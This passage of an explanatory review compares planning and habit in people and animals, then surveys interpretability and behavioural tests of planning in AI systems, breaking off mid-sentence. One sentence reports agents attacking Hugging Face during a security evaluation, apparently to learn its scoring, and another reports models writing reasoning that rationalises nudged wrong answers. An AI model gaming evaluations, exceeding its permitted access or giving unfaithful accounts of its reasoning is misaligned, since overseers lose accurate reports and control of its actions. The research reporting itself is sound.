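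People with Parkinson's disease and amnesic people had opposite results, a pattern that psychologists call a *double dissociation* and treat as evidence that forecasting and remembering depend on at least partly separate mechanisms. If forecasting were simply the harder part of the test, that could explain why the people with Parkinson's disease did badly at it, but not why the amnesic people could forecast yet struggled to remember.

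Later research has weakened this conclusion. *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems* reports growing doubt about whether people learn the task without conscious memory. A player who notices and remembers that one card usually means rain will be right in about three quarters of the rounds in which that card appears. Even if the learning is unconscious, it need not produce a habit in the strict sense, which would persist after the forecast had stopped being worth anything. Nobody tested whether the patients would keep giving the forecast in that case.

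Parkinson's disease also affects more than habit learning. In *Advanced Parkinson's disease effect on goal-directed and habitual processes*, 16 patients and 20 healthy people learned by trial and error which way to move a joystick for each of three patterns. The researchers counted mistakes made before the first correct response, while people were still looking for the answer, separately from later mistakes, when the response should have been starting to become habitual. The patients were slower to learn in both phases. Only the later problem was worse in people with more severe disease and still present in a second session a few hours afterwards. This supports a link between the striatum and habit.

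A double dissociation also cannot show how much healthy people use each mechanism. Amnesic patients may show that someone can learn to forecast without remembering the lessons, but healthy people might still rely mainly on memory for the same task. An injured brain may also differ from a healthy one in more than the missing part, because people find new ways to cope.

### Washing again and again

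People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) feel driven to repeat acts such as washing their hands or checking a lock. *Obsessive‐compulsive disorder* contrasts washing once after using the toilet, to avoid contamination, with washing ten times. Patients often know that the extra washing achieves nothing, yet they cannot stop, so it looks like a habit they can no longer control.

*Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* reviews an experiment in which people learned by trial and error which responses earned points. Some of the outcomes then became worthless, and patients with OCD were worse than healthy people at holding back the responses that led to those outcomes. The patients also knew less about which response led to which outcome, although they knew which response went with which signal.

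That gap in their knowledge might also explain why they carried on. Someone who does not know which button earned the worthless outcome cannot tell which one to stop pressing, even if they want to stop. A different test partly answers this objection. Experimenters can weaken the connection between an action and its reward, for instance by giving the reward just as often when the person does nothing. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* reports that patients adjusted their behaviour less than they should have, even though they said they had noticed their actions now made less difference. The review also mentions that findings of this kind vary somewhat in how well they replicate.

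Clinicians disagree about what drives compulsions in everyday life. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* explains that, in cognitive-behavioural theories, compulsions serve a purpose, such as preventing harm. A man who believes that his hands are still dangerous after nine washes has a reason to wash them again, even if the belief is false. In the version of the habit theory set out in *A trans-diagnostic perspective on obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a situation triggers the urge to wash, and the urge then causes the frightening thoughts. To decide between the theories, researchers would have to remove a patient's fear and see whether the washing stopped, which is much harder than making points worthless in an experiment.

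If the habit theory is right, patients with OCD might have unusually strong habits or, as de Wit and colleagues suspect, unusually weak goal-directed control. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* reports similarly weak control in people with alcohol use disorder, binge-eating disorder and gambling disorder, and it is often weaker in more severe cases. Weak goal-directed control may therefore contribute to many kinds of compulsive behaviour, but it cannot by itself explain why one person washes their hands and another gambles.

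## Theories of how planning and habit share control

Weak goal-directed control may contribute to compulsions, but planning every action would also be a mistake. Someone who compared every route and breakfast option each morning would be late for work, and would mostly choose what she chose the day before. Theories of how planning and habit work together therefore usually start from the idea that planning is only sometimes worth the time and effort. They differ on how the mind decides when to plan, and on whether habit competes with planning or operates as part of it.

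### When planning is worth the time

In the invented morning hour, the commuter spent three minutes planning a route and avoided a 40-minute queue at the closed bridge. Suppose the bridge closes on one working day in 200 and her usual route is best on the other 199. If she planned every morning without any news of a closure, she would spend 600 minutes planning over 200 working days to save 40 minutes on average.

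A radio report that the bridge is closed reverses the calculation. Even if such reports are right only nine times out of ten, planning now saves 36 minutes on average, which is 12 times its cost. The general rule is to plan if

(chance that planning leads to a better choice) × (average improvement when it does) > (cost of planning).

With these numbers, she should plan whenever she thinks the chance of a closure is above 7.5% (3 ÷ 40). If she can rely on the radio to warn her, she will plan her route on about one morning in 200, even though she could plan it every day. A low share of planned behaviour therefore doesn't show that someone plans badly.

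Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, built a rule of this kind into a model of how animals learn. For each action, the simulated animal stores a range of plausible values based on past rewards. Finding out an action's exact value helps only if it changes the choice, either because the favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up or because another action turns out to be better than the favourite. The average improvement across the plausible values is the *value of perfect information*, or VPI. The animal works out where an action leads only if

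VPI > *R* × *τ*,

where *τ* is the time this takes and *R* is the average reward the animal has been earning per unit of time. The right-hand side is what it could have earned by acting instead of thinking.

Early in training, the ranges of plausible values for different actions overlap, so planning can help the animal choose between them. With practice the ranges separate, and planning is unlikely to change the animal's choice. In simulations with one lever and one food, planning stopped after almost 100 rewarded trials. If the food lost its value after 40 trials, the simulated animal immediately pressed the lever less, but if this happened after 240 trials, it kept pressing for a while. The model also fits the behaviour of real rats, which pause at junctions in a maze and look from one path to the other, but do this less as they get to know the maze.

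Deciding whether to plan must itself be quick, or it would use up the time that habit saves. Keramati and colleagues calculate VPI from the stored values alone, which keeps the calculation fast but leaves out any news the person has just heard. They acknowledge that verbal instructions can change what a person knows without changing the stored values, and a radio report would do the same. Their model implies that the commuter would hear about the closure, drive to the bridge anyway, and start planning only after some bad mornings had made her usual route look doubtful. People do sometimes behave like this, but a complete theory would also have to explain why they often check a map before leaving.

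### Trusting the more reliable method

In an older theory, which Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, model-based and model-free control each estimate an action's value, and the less uncertain estimate determines what the animal does. The theory does not include a comparison of costs and benefits.

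Planning is more reliable at first because it makes better use of limited experience. Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then visit a tray to get food. A model-free learner first learns that the tray is worth visiting, and only later uses the tray's value to learn that the lever is worth pressing. A planner that has seen what each action leads to can connect the two immediately. The model-free learner's stored values improve with practice, but neither method's estimates ever become certain, because the world may change and gradually make old experience less relevant. Planning also adds error at each step because a planner has to leave out some possibilities.

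In an invented example, the uncertainty of a stored value settles at 0.010 after long training, while the uncertainty of planning is 0.005 plus 0.004 for each step to the food. Visiting the tray is one step from the food, so planning has the lower uncertainty (0.009) and controls the action. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, so planning's uncertainty is 0.013 and the stored value controls the action instead.

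This explains why long training can make lever pressing habitual but often doesn't when rats learn two actions for two foods, since each action then gets a smaller share of their experience. It also predicts that a rat may keep pressing the lever for food it no longer wants while visiting the tray less often. One experiment found fewer tray visits, but the difference was statistically reliable only when the researchers combined three groups of rats.

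Experiments on rats' brains provide better evidence that the two methods exist side by side. Rats with damage to the outer part of the striatum learn to press a lever fairly normally, but stay goal-directed however long they train. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats behave habitually. When researchers temporarily switched off another prefrontal area in overtrained rats, goal-directed behaviour returned, so training had not erased what the rats knew about the lever and the food.

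The theories differ over whether the size of the benefit from planning matters. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory, only the reliability of each estimate determines whether planning or habit takes control. Under the cost-benefit rule, rats with two equally attractive foods should keep planning, because neither food becomes clearly more valuable, while rats with one clearly better food should eventually form a habit. Most experiments cannot distinguish between the theories, because both predict that rats with two equally good foods will keep planning. Testing well-trained rats with two unequal foods would be more informative.

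Experiments with people give some support to the cost-benefit rule. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* reports two experiments in which people planned more when planning was more accurate than model-free choice. Either theory could explain that result, but people also plan less when less money is at stake, which a rule based only on reliability does not explain.

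The original two-step task is poorly suited to testing this. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) reports that simulated players who planned in that task earned no more on average than those who did not, so larger prizes gave people no good reason to plan. It also describes an experiment in which planning had almost no influence on players' choices during rounds when they had to remember two numbers. This suggests that planning uses mental resources that people also need for other things.

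On either theory, the planned share is the proportion of choices that planning controlled. This share has a single value for a given person in given circumstances, but it depends as much on the circumstances as on the person. If the bridge closed on one day in ten and the radio never mentioned it, planning would save the commuter an average of four minutes each morning. Planning takes three minutes, so she should then plan every day instead of one day in 200.

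### Planning that relies on habit

A single choice may combine both methods. The rule of Keramati and colleagues applies to each option separately, so their simulated animal can work out where one action leads and rely on stored values for the others. Daw, Niv and Dayan note that computer programs often search part of the way along a path and use stored values for the rest. The commuter might plan how to get to the ring road and use a model-free value for the rest of the route, remembering only that the ring road is usually quick.

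Habits can also guide which options a planner considers. *Habits of Mind* (Éltető and Dayan, 2023) describes a program that solves puzzles by fitting blocks into a silhouette. The program searches a tree of possible moves, but it also learns which moves tended to follow one another in its earlier solutions. It searches familiar continuations first, and can add two or three blocks in one step without examining the positions in between.

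They trained the program on 19 puzzles, letting it examine 50 positions in each, and then reduced that limit in stages to 12, 8, 5 and 1. Under these tighter limits, it did better than a version without habits on puzzles that contained a familiar group of blocks, but had no advantage on the others. Its habits also affected which solution it found, since it tended to place the blocks in the usual order even when other orders would have worked equally well.

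This was a simulation, so it does not show that people plan the same way, but there is evidence that people solving long planning problems increasingly repeat parts of their earlier solutions. If people do plan like this, the number of planned choices is a poor measure of how much planning a person did. An experienced cook and a beginner may both plan a dinner for eight, but the cook can treat "make the sauce" as one step, while the beginner has to plan the steps within it, such as adding the flour.

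### Routines chosen as a whole

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine go further and treat a habit as a sequence of actions that a planner selects as a single option. Morris and Cushman, in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, illustrate the idea with a woman who chooses to "drive to work". Starting the car and turning left then follow automatically, without separate decisions. She pays little attention to new information once the sequence is under way, which would explain why she may end up at a bridge she knows is closed.

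Dezfouli and Balleine argued that people in the two-step task might plan every choice and still appear model-free. A player can choose only the first move, or choose a pair of moves, such as "left, then right", and press both keys whatever screen appears in between. If the pair wins, the player tends to choose it again, even if the win came by the unusual route. Researchers would take this repetition as a sign of model-free control.

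Morris and Cushman pointed out that this explanation depends on how the original game ends. Every round ends with either money or no money, so a player who ignored the middle screen would know that the pair had won, but not by which route. In their first experiment, they gave each of the four possible endings its own picture and a changing value between −5 and 5 points. A planner who reached a good ending by the unusual route could now see which ending it was and choose the pair that usually led there.

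The 96 players were still more likely to repeat their first choice after a good result, whichever route they had taken. Planned pairs cannot easily explain this, but the players seem to have used pairs too. After a good result, they tended to repeat both key presses, even when the second screen differed from the one in the previous round, and they pressed the second key faster when they did so.

The second experiment tested how people chose the pairs. Both first moves now led to the same red screen one time in five, so the points a player won there were no reason to prefer either move. The 197 players in the analysis were still more likely to repeat their first move after a good result on the red screen, as model-free control predicts. A good result there did not make them more likely to repeat the whole pair, although good results on the usual screens did. They seem to have chosen pairs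 by planning, but past rewards seem to have directly influenced their choice of single moves.

This is fairly good evidence that both accounts are partly right, but players' misunderstanding of the game could still explain some of the results. A player who believed in lucky streaks might have expected the same first move to lead to the red screen again. Morris and Cushman excluded 84 people who said they had not believed one of two key rules, but others may have had doubts they did not report. The evidence for pairs was also weaker when they fitted whole models to the choices in the first experiment. They estimated a 40% probability that a strategy without pairs was the most common.

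If habits are sequences that people choose by planning, the planned share depends on the level at which one counts, such as whole journeys or single turns. On the day of the train strike, the commuter's neighbour planned his only journey but none of its turns, so his planned share was 100% for journeys and 0% for turns. Each level has one correct answer, and there is no obvious reason to prefer any one level.

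### Repetition without reward

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig (2019) proposed that habits form when repeating an action in a situation strengthens the link between the two, whether or not the action brings a reward. Habits in their model do not depend on stored values. A separate goal-directed process chooses actions by the value of their outcomes, and a third process weighs the two influences.

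A simple version of the idea shows how it differs from model-free control. Suppose the strength *H* of a habit starts at zero and changes each time the person repeats the action:

*H* ← *H* + 0.1 × (1 − *H*).

After 20 mornings on the same route, *H* is about 0.88. If terrible traffic then makes the route useless for five mornings but the commuter keeps taking it, *H* rises to 0.93, because repetition strengthens it. A model-free value also involves no looking ahead, but it depends on how each journey turns out, so with the same learning rate it would fall from 1 to 0.59 over those five mornings.

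This comes closer to the classical idea of a habit that persists even when its outcome is worthless. It may also explain why people's model-free scores in the two-step task did not predict their habits in a devaluation test. In a chapter on goal-directed decisions, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues call the usual equation of habits with model-free learning tenuous in key respects, including the idea that habits depend on reinforcement.

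A tendency to repeat actions could also be mistaken for a cost-benefit calculation. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes a model that counts how often a person has made each choice in a particular task. In a new task, expected rewards mostly determine the first few decisions, and the count then becomes more important. The person may seem to have worked out that planning is no longer worth the effort, but a simple count would produce the same change. A decline in planning with practice is therefore weak evidence for the cost-benefit rule, and experiments that vary the amount at stake are more useful.

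On this view, the planned share of behaviour would be a weight, like *w* in the two-step task, rather than a count of actions. But the weight of expected outcomes would measure more than planning. For example, a woman who buys the coffee brand she remembers enjoying is influenced by its value to her, even though she has not compared it with anything.

### Habitual goals and planned means

People may sometimes choose a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris argued for this in 2015, in research suggesting that past rewards can make people more likely to adopt a goal, much as rewards strengthen a simple action. Suppose a man has often enjoyed a curry on a Friday. When he leaves work this Friday, he sets out to get one without considering anything else. His usual restaurant is shut, so he compares two others by price and distance and plans a route to the better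 one.

Dezfouli and Balleine's account puts planning at the top and automatic steps underneath, whereas the man's Friday has habit at the top and planning underneath. Behaviour may well alternate between planning and habit. Kool and colleagues give the example of someone who habitually checks traffic reports before leaving work, which helps them plan a route. Checking may itself involve some planning, such as working out which radio station to try.

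The commuter at the bridge would benefit from a habit of listening for closures each morning, and that habit would then determine when she planned. If listening took ten seconds a morning, it would add up to about 33 minutes over 200 days. It would save her 37 minutes, because she would avoid a 40-minute queue after three minutes of planning.

It is unclear how often past rewards determine people's goals in this way. In their second experiment, Morris and Cushman found no sign that stored values controlled the choice of whole sequences, which might suggest that model-free control works mainly on small actions. But they caution against reading much into this null result, and choosing a pair of key presses is not much like an everyday decision such as whether to have a curry.

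If habits select goals, people could plan a large share of their behaviour without having thought about what to aim for. The man did a good deal of planning on Friday evening but never considered whether to eat at home. A researcher would need separate figures for goals and means, and a person could score high on one and low on the other.

### Whether habits always serve a goal

In all of these theories, some habits can run without a current goal. Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska (2020) argue instead that specific goals drive all human actions, including habitual ones. They give the example of a professor who walks to the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. The usual explanation is that the familiar path triggered the walk, but they argue that he had a lingering goal of using the old entrance, which overrode his goal of using the new one.

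Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, object that nobody could disprove this theory, because however many goals an experiment rules out, the theory's defenders can always suggest another. Wood, Mazar and Neal accept that habits often fit people's goals, but say this does not show that goals trigger them. Someone who reaches for a seat belt doesn't need to think about safety, even unconsciously, on every journey.

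One experiment makes the goal explanation harder to defend. Hungry people practised choosing carrots when they saw an abstract image, and later chose between carrots and M&Ms. Those who had practised a lot chose carrots more often when the image was on the screen than when it was not. An abstract image gives people little reason to want carrots, so a defender of the goal explanation would have to say that practice had linked the image to a goal of eating carrots, which is close to describing a habit.

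Wood, Mazar and Neal also reanalysed three experiments by Jan De Houwer and colleagues that had seemed to support the goal theory. Participants first learned whether to press the left or right key for each picture of fruit to earn points. The experimenters then announced that the opposite key would now earn the points for each picture. Participants switched successfully, which De Houwer and colleagues took as evidence that the participants were pursuing points rather than following habits.

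The reanalysis used response times to look for hidden habits, as Luque and colleagues had done in the diamond task. People were slower on the items designed to encourage habits. The figures imply that the gap was about 0.2 seconds just after the change and had almost disappeared by the 36th trial.

This result fits the idea that people were suppressing a habit, but a lingering goal of pressing the old key could also take time to overcome. The analysis compared different kinds of item after the change, so some of the gap might be because the slower items were harder. Wood, Mazar and Neal acknowledge another weakness: people had practised all the items extensively and may have formed habits for the others too.

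In one study, people tired themselves by using their weaker hand for everyday tasks. On those days they performed more of their habits, including ones that conflicted with their goals. If goals drive all habits, tiredness must strengthen goals that people say they do not have. A simpler explanation is that tired people are less able to stop themselves. On balance, the evidence favours the view that habits can run without a current goal, though mostly because the goal theory needs a new goal to explain each result that does not fit it.

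Even if Kruglanski and Szumowska are right that all behaviour is goal-driven, the planned share could still be 1%, because behaviour can be goal-driven in their sense without being planned. The professor, for example, did not compare the two entrances before walking to the wrong one.

### Plans that last for years

The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of plans, which he developed in the 1980s, gives the strongest reason to count routine behaviour as planned. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own future actions. On his account, a plan is a commitment that settles a question, so they do not have to reconsider it each time it comes up. A plan usually leaves the details for later and rules out options that conflict with it. For example, someone who has agreed to drive two colleagues to work does not need to consider taking the train.

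Such a commitment would be useless if people reconsidered it every morning, but never reconsidering it would be dangerous. Bratman therefore thought that a reasonable person keeps to a plan by default but reconsiders it when something important changes. This resembles the cost-benefit rule, except that the commuter on a normal day is carrying out an old decision rather than just not making a new one.

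Suppose a driver spent two hours six years ago comparing routes from her new house and has driven the best one on 230 days a year since. At 25 minutes each, those 1,380 journeys add up to 575 hours, so the planning took about 0.3% as long as the driving. The planned share is tiny if it means time spent planning, but 100% if it means behaviour that follows a plan the person once made and still accepts.

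The larger figure depends on her still accepting the plan. As with the two nurses' identical phone records, her journeys alone cannot show whether she does. If her firm moved across town and she worked out a new route, she would be keeping a commitment to get to work by a good road. If she kept turning left at the church, habit would be controlling at least part of the journey, and might have been for years.

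## Tests of whether AI systems plan

Researchers can test for planning more directly in an AI system than in the two nurses, whose phone records could not show which of them had planned her week. They can record the activity inside the system, change part of that activity and run the same situation again to see whether the behaviour changes. So far they have done this mostly with puzzles and short poems.

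### Three kinds of machine planning

Some AI systems plan because their programmers wrote a search into the code, so nobody needs an experiment to find out whether they search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that uses a model of its game to search for the moves with the best predicted long-term results. Its nearest human counterpart is someone working through moves and replies in four-in-a-row.

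A neural network can also learn to look ahead during training, without anyone programming it to. One network that solves box-pushing puzzles seems to work out a route for each box before moving it. This kind of planning is the hardest to establish, because the same moves might come from many learned rules of thumb.

Language models, which produce text one word or part of a word at a time, can write out their reasoning before they answer or act. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained largely by reinforcement learning, sometimes corrects itself partway through this reasoning. The nearest human counterpart is a chess player thinking aloud, as the players in de Groot's studies did.

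A language model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which experimenters nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. The same doubt applies to the estimate of how far language models look ahead in four-in-a-row, because it relied on their written reasoning. The text could leave out some of the search inside the network, or describe a search that had no effect on the move.

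### Changing a plan inside a network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a network that learned the game by trial and error on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. Its training was model-free, meaning that nobody gave it a model of how the game works, but it could still have learned to predict the results of its moves.

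Bush and colleagues would call the network a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers, called *linear probes*, to predict from the network's activity what would later happen on each square, such as which way the network would next push a box off it. These probes predicted much better than similar ones given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

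These routes improved when the network had more time. When the researchers made it stand still for the first five moves, which allowed 15 extra rounds of internal computation, the probes' predictions became more accurate. In some puzzles, a direct but impossible route appeared first, then a longer route that worked replaced it. It looks as if the network was evaluating the routes, but the evidence for this comes from selected examples.

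The researchers then changed the plan directly. They made 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which one box could be pushed along a short or a long route to its target. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. The researchers altered its activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and they added a pointer towards the long route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. They tried the change in each of the network's three layers, which process the board in turn.

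| Plan changed | Success in layer 1 | Success in layer 2 | Success in layer 3 | Success with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28% to 34% |
| The box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4% to 32% |

The network's moves evidently depend on the plan the probes found, most clearly for the player's own route. The experiment is weaker evidence that the network compares routes, because the researchers marked the short route as unusable on every move, which could have ruled it out without any comparison.

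Earlier research had found similar evidence. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that they could predict a network's moves about 50 steps ahead from its internal plan. The network also sometimes paced in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gave it extra time to compute. The 50 steps are not comparable with the five or six that people seem to look ahead in four-in-a-row, because a Sokoban step may be just a move of one square along a corridor, and Sokoban has no opponent.

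Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some parts of the network store the direction in which a box will move from each square. Connections between these parts extend a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A negative signal can also travel back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can develop.

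This is close to planning in the sense used here, but the network had learned one kind of puzzle from 250 million moves of practice. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic investigated how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming line. The model could improvise, choosing each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it.

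As Maar and colleagues recount, the model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had trained a second network to break the model's activity down into *features*, each of which tends to respond to one idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the change affected the middle of the line as well as the end.

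*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) gives further details of the experiment. Changing the features had an effect only at the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for a chosen word in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model did not always plan.

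In the terms used here, this is better evidence of an intention than of planning. The model appears to have selected a final word and then chosen the other words to suit it. Two candidate words were active at once, possibly as part of a comparison, but the experiment does not show that the model worked out the consequences of each before selecting one.

### The same test on other models

Claude is proprietary, so researchers outside Anthropic have studied models whose internal workings are public. Maar and colleagues tested 23 of these, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For each model, they averaged the activity over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines ending in another, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single point. Most models then produced the first rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

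Words earlier in the line changed too. One model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards a rhyme in "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether lines lead up to their rhymes, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model complete the second line. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan.

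However, the last word of the first line was the only position where the method worked in all the models. Only two kinds, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B (with 9 and 27 billion parameters), also responded strongly at the line break. Changing the activity at the last word is much like changing the word itself, so a model that improvised would also produce the new rhyme, because it would refer back to the altered word when it reached the end of the second line.

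*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguished the information present in a model at the line break of a poem from the information the model uses. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. When the researchers replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme. The other models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

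Jacopin tested four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break had a strong but very brief effect. In one model, the next line began with the injected word in 703 of 720 samples, but its rhyme did not change to match that word. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word and still ends with the poem's original rhyme. Jacopin then copied all the activity at the line break from one poem into another that differed only in the last word of the third line.

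| Model | Change at the line break | Lines that ended as the change intended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a new word | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Activity from a poem with another rhyme | 63% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Activity from a poem with another rhyme | Near 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Activity from a poem with another rhyme | Near 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Activity from a poem with another rhyme | 0.9% (0.3% with no change) |

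The methods differ somewhat, and the 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with an uncertainty range of 48% to 78%. But the contrast between the models is far too large for these limitations to explain. Model size cannot fully explain it either, because a model more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B does not show the effect.

Jacopin treats the result for small models as limiting the scope of Anthropic's finding rather than refuting it. Improvisation is the simplest explanation, but these models might store a plan somewhere the test did not cover, such as at the last word of the previous line.

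Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word leads it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. In their simplest task, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the word after that is "accountant". People do this all the time when they speak, usually without noticing.

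Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the coming word made "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold made "an" much more likely where the model had failed to write it.

The evidence of planning was weaker for rhyming. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme in the larger models, but the earlier words in the second line did not lead up to the new rhyme. The new line without its last word led to the new rhyme no more often than the original line did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several words ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

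Maar and colleagues may have reached a more positive conclusion because their test was easier to pass. They asked whether a line led to its rhyme more often than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen asked whether a changed line led to the new rhyme more often than the old line did. But Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme during this comparison, which might have hidden a small contribution from the line's words. It is fairly clear that some language models look a word or two ahead, and that a few settle on a rhyme at the start of a line. There is much less evidence that they compare alternatives.

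### Using an ability in pursuit of a goal

Other researchers study only what AI systems do. A system can fail at a task because it lacks an ability or because it does not use one it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure that separates the two. Suppose a model can read prices and add them up correctly, but when asked which of five shops is cheapest for a basket of shopping, it checks only two before answering. It had the abilities to do better, so it gets a low score for goal-directedness rather than for arithmetic.

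The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Their measure captures something like effort, which differs somewhat from what an outcome devaluation test measures. A model might check all five shops because training had made checking routine, and might keep checking after the user said that price no longer mattered.

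*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered the surroundings and goals of an agent, meaning a language model that takes actions as well as producing text. The agent coped with changes that left a task equally hard, and with goals it had to reach on the way to another goal. But the difficulty of the task affected its behaviour, as did irrelevant cues that resembled goals.

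The sensitivity to difficulty may reflect limited ability rather than weak pursuit of the goal. The distraction is stronger evidence of weak pursuit. It resembles the behaviour of the patient with frontal lobe damage who tore open a teabag when related objects lay nearby, though the causes are probably different.

### Errors on longer tasks

If a system pursues the wrong goal consistently, its errors should follow a pattern. If it loses track of what it is doing, its errors should vary from one attempt to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures this by running a model repeatedly on the same task and splitting its error into *bias*, the part that stays the same, and *variance*, the part that changes. The share due to variance is the error-incoherence:

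incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that answers 90 every time has a bias of −10 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half is right on average, so its bias is 0, its variance is 100 and its incoherence is 1. Both models have an average squared error of 100.

The researchers found that incoherence increased with the length of reasoning or the number of actions. This held for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. Larger Qwen 3 models gave better answers than smaller ones, but for the same length of reasoning, their errors were about as incoherent.

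Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty might have explained the pattern. To check this, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual for that question from those with less. Even then, the longer attempts were more incoherent. This comparison controls for differences between questions, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, since an attempt may become long because it has already gone wrong.

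Incoherent errors are also poor evidence that a system does not plan. The program that van Opheusden and colleagues used to imitate human players searches several moves ahead, yet it makes varied mistakes because its evaluations contain random errors. Habit can produce coherent errors, such as driving to the same closed bridge every morning. The results are more relevant to whether a system can keep to one aim throughout a long task, and they suggest that this becomes harder as the task goes on. The models tested on software repairs included OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, both released in 2025, and later systems can complete much longer tasks.

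### What a task horizon measures

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on long tasks by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

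The 16 hours are a person's working time, not the time the model spent, and they do not show how many steps the model considered before acting. A carpenter could spend two days driving in nails using only Miller, Galanter and Pribram's loop of testing and hitting, and so finish a 16-hour task without thinking beyond the next blow. But a chess player may look several moves ahead in under a minute.

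A model's horizon can also grow without deeper planning if the model makes fewer mistakes or corrects more of them. Suppose that a 16-hour task consists of 192 five-minute steps, and that one uncorrected mistake makes the whole task fail. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*¹⁹², which is one half when *p* is about 99.64%. If training halves the rate of mistakes from 0.36% to 0.18% per step, without changing how far ahead the model plans, the horizon doubles to about 32 hours.

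Real software projects involve different kinds of steps, and some would be hard to finish without any planning. Success on long software tasks is therefore indirect evidence that a model can organise its work, which Shallice and Burgess's patients could not do with a few errands. It cannot show how much of that organisation came from comparing options in advance and how much from reacting to each result.

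The same difficulty arises with behaviour outside ordinary tests. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. This suggests that their behaviour was organised around a goal, but it doesn't show how far ahead any of them planned.

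### Simulated people with habits

Most AI systems that imitate people's daily lives choose actions only by how well they serve a goal. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added habits in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*. Each of their simulated people draws on a collection of 571 habitual behaviours taken from earlier studies. Something in the simulated surroundings can trigger a habit if it resembles that habit's cue. Meanwhile, a language model proposes actions that would serve the current goal, such as preparing dinner, then predicts and scores the result of each.

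An arbiter then chooses between the actions, using a rule based on Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's model of habit. The pull of each action is

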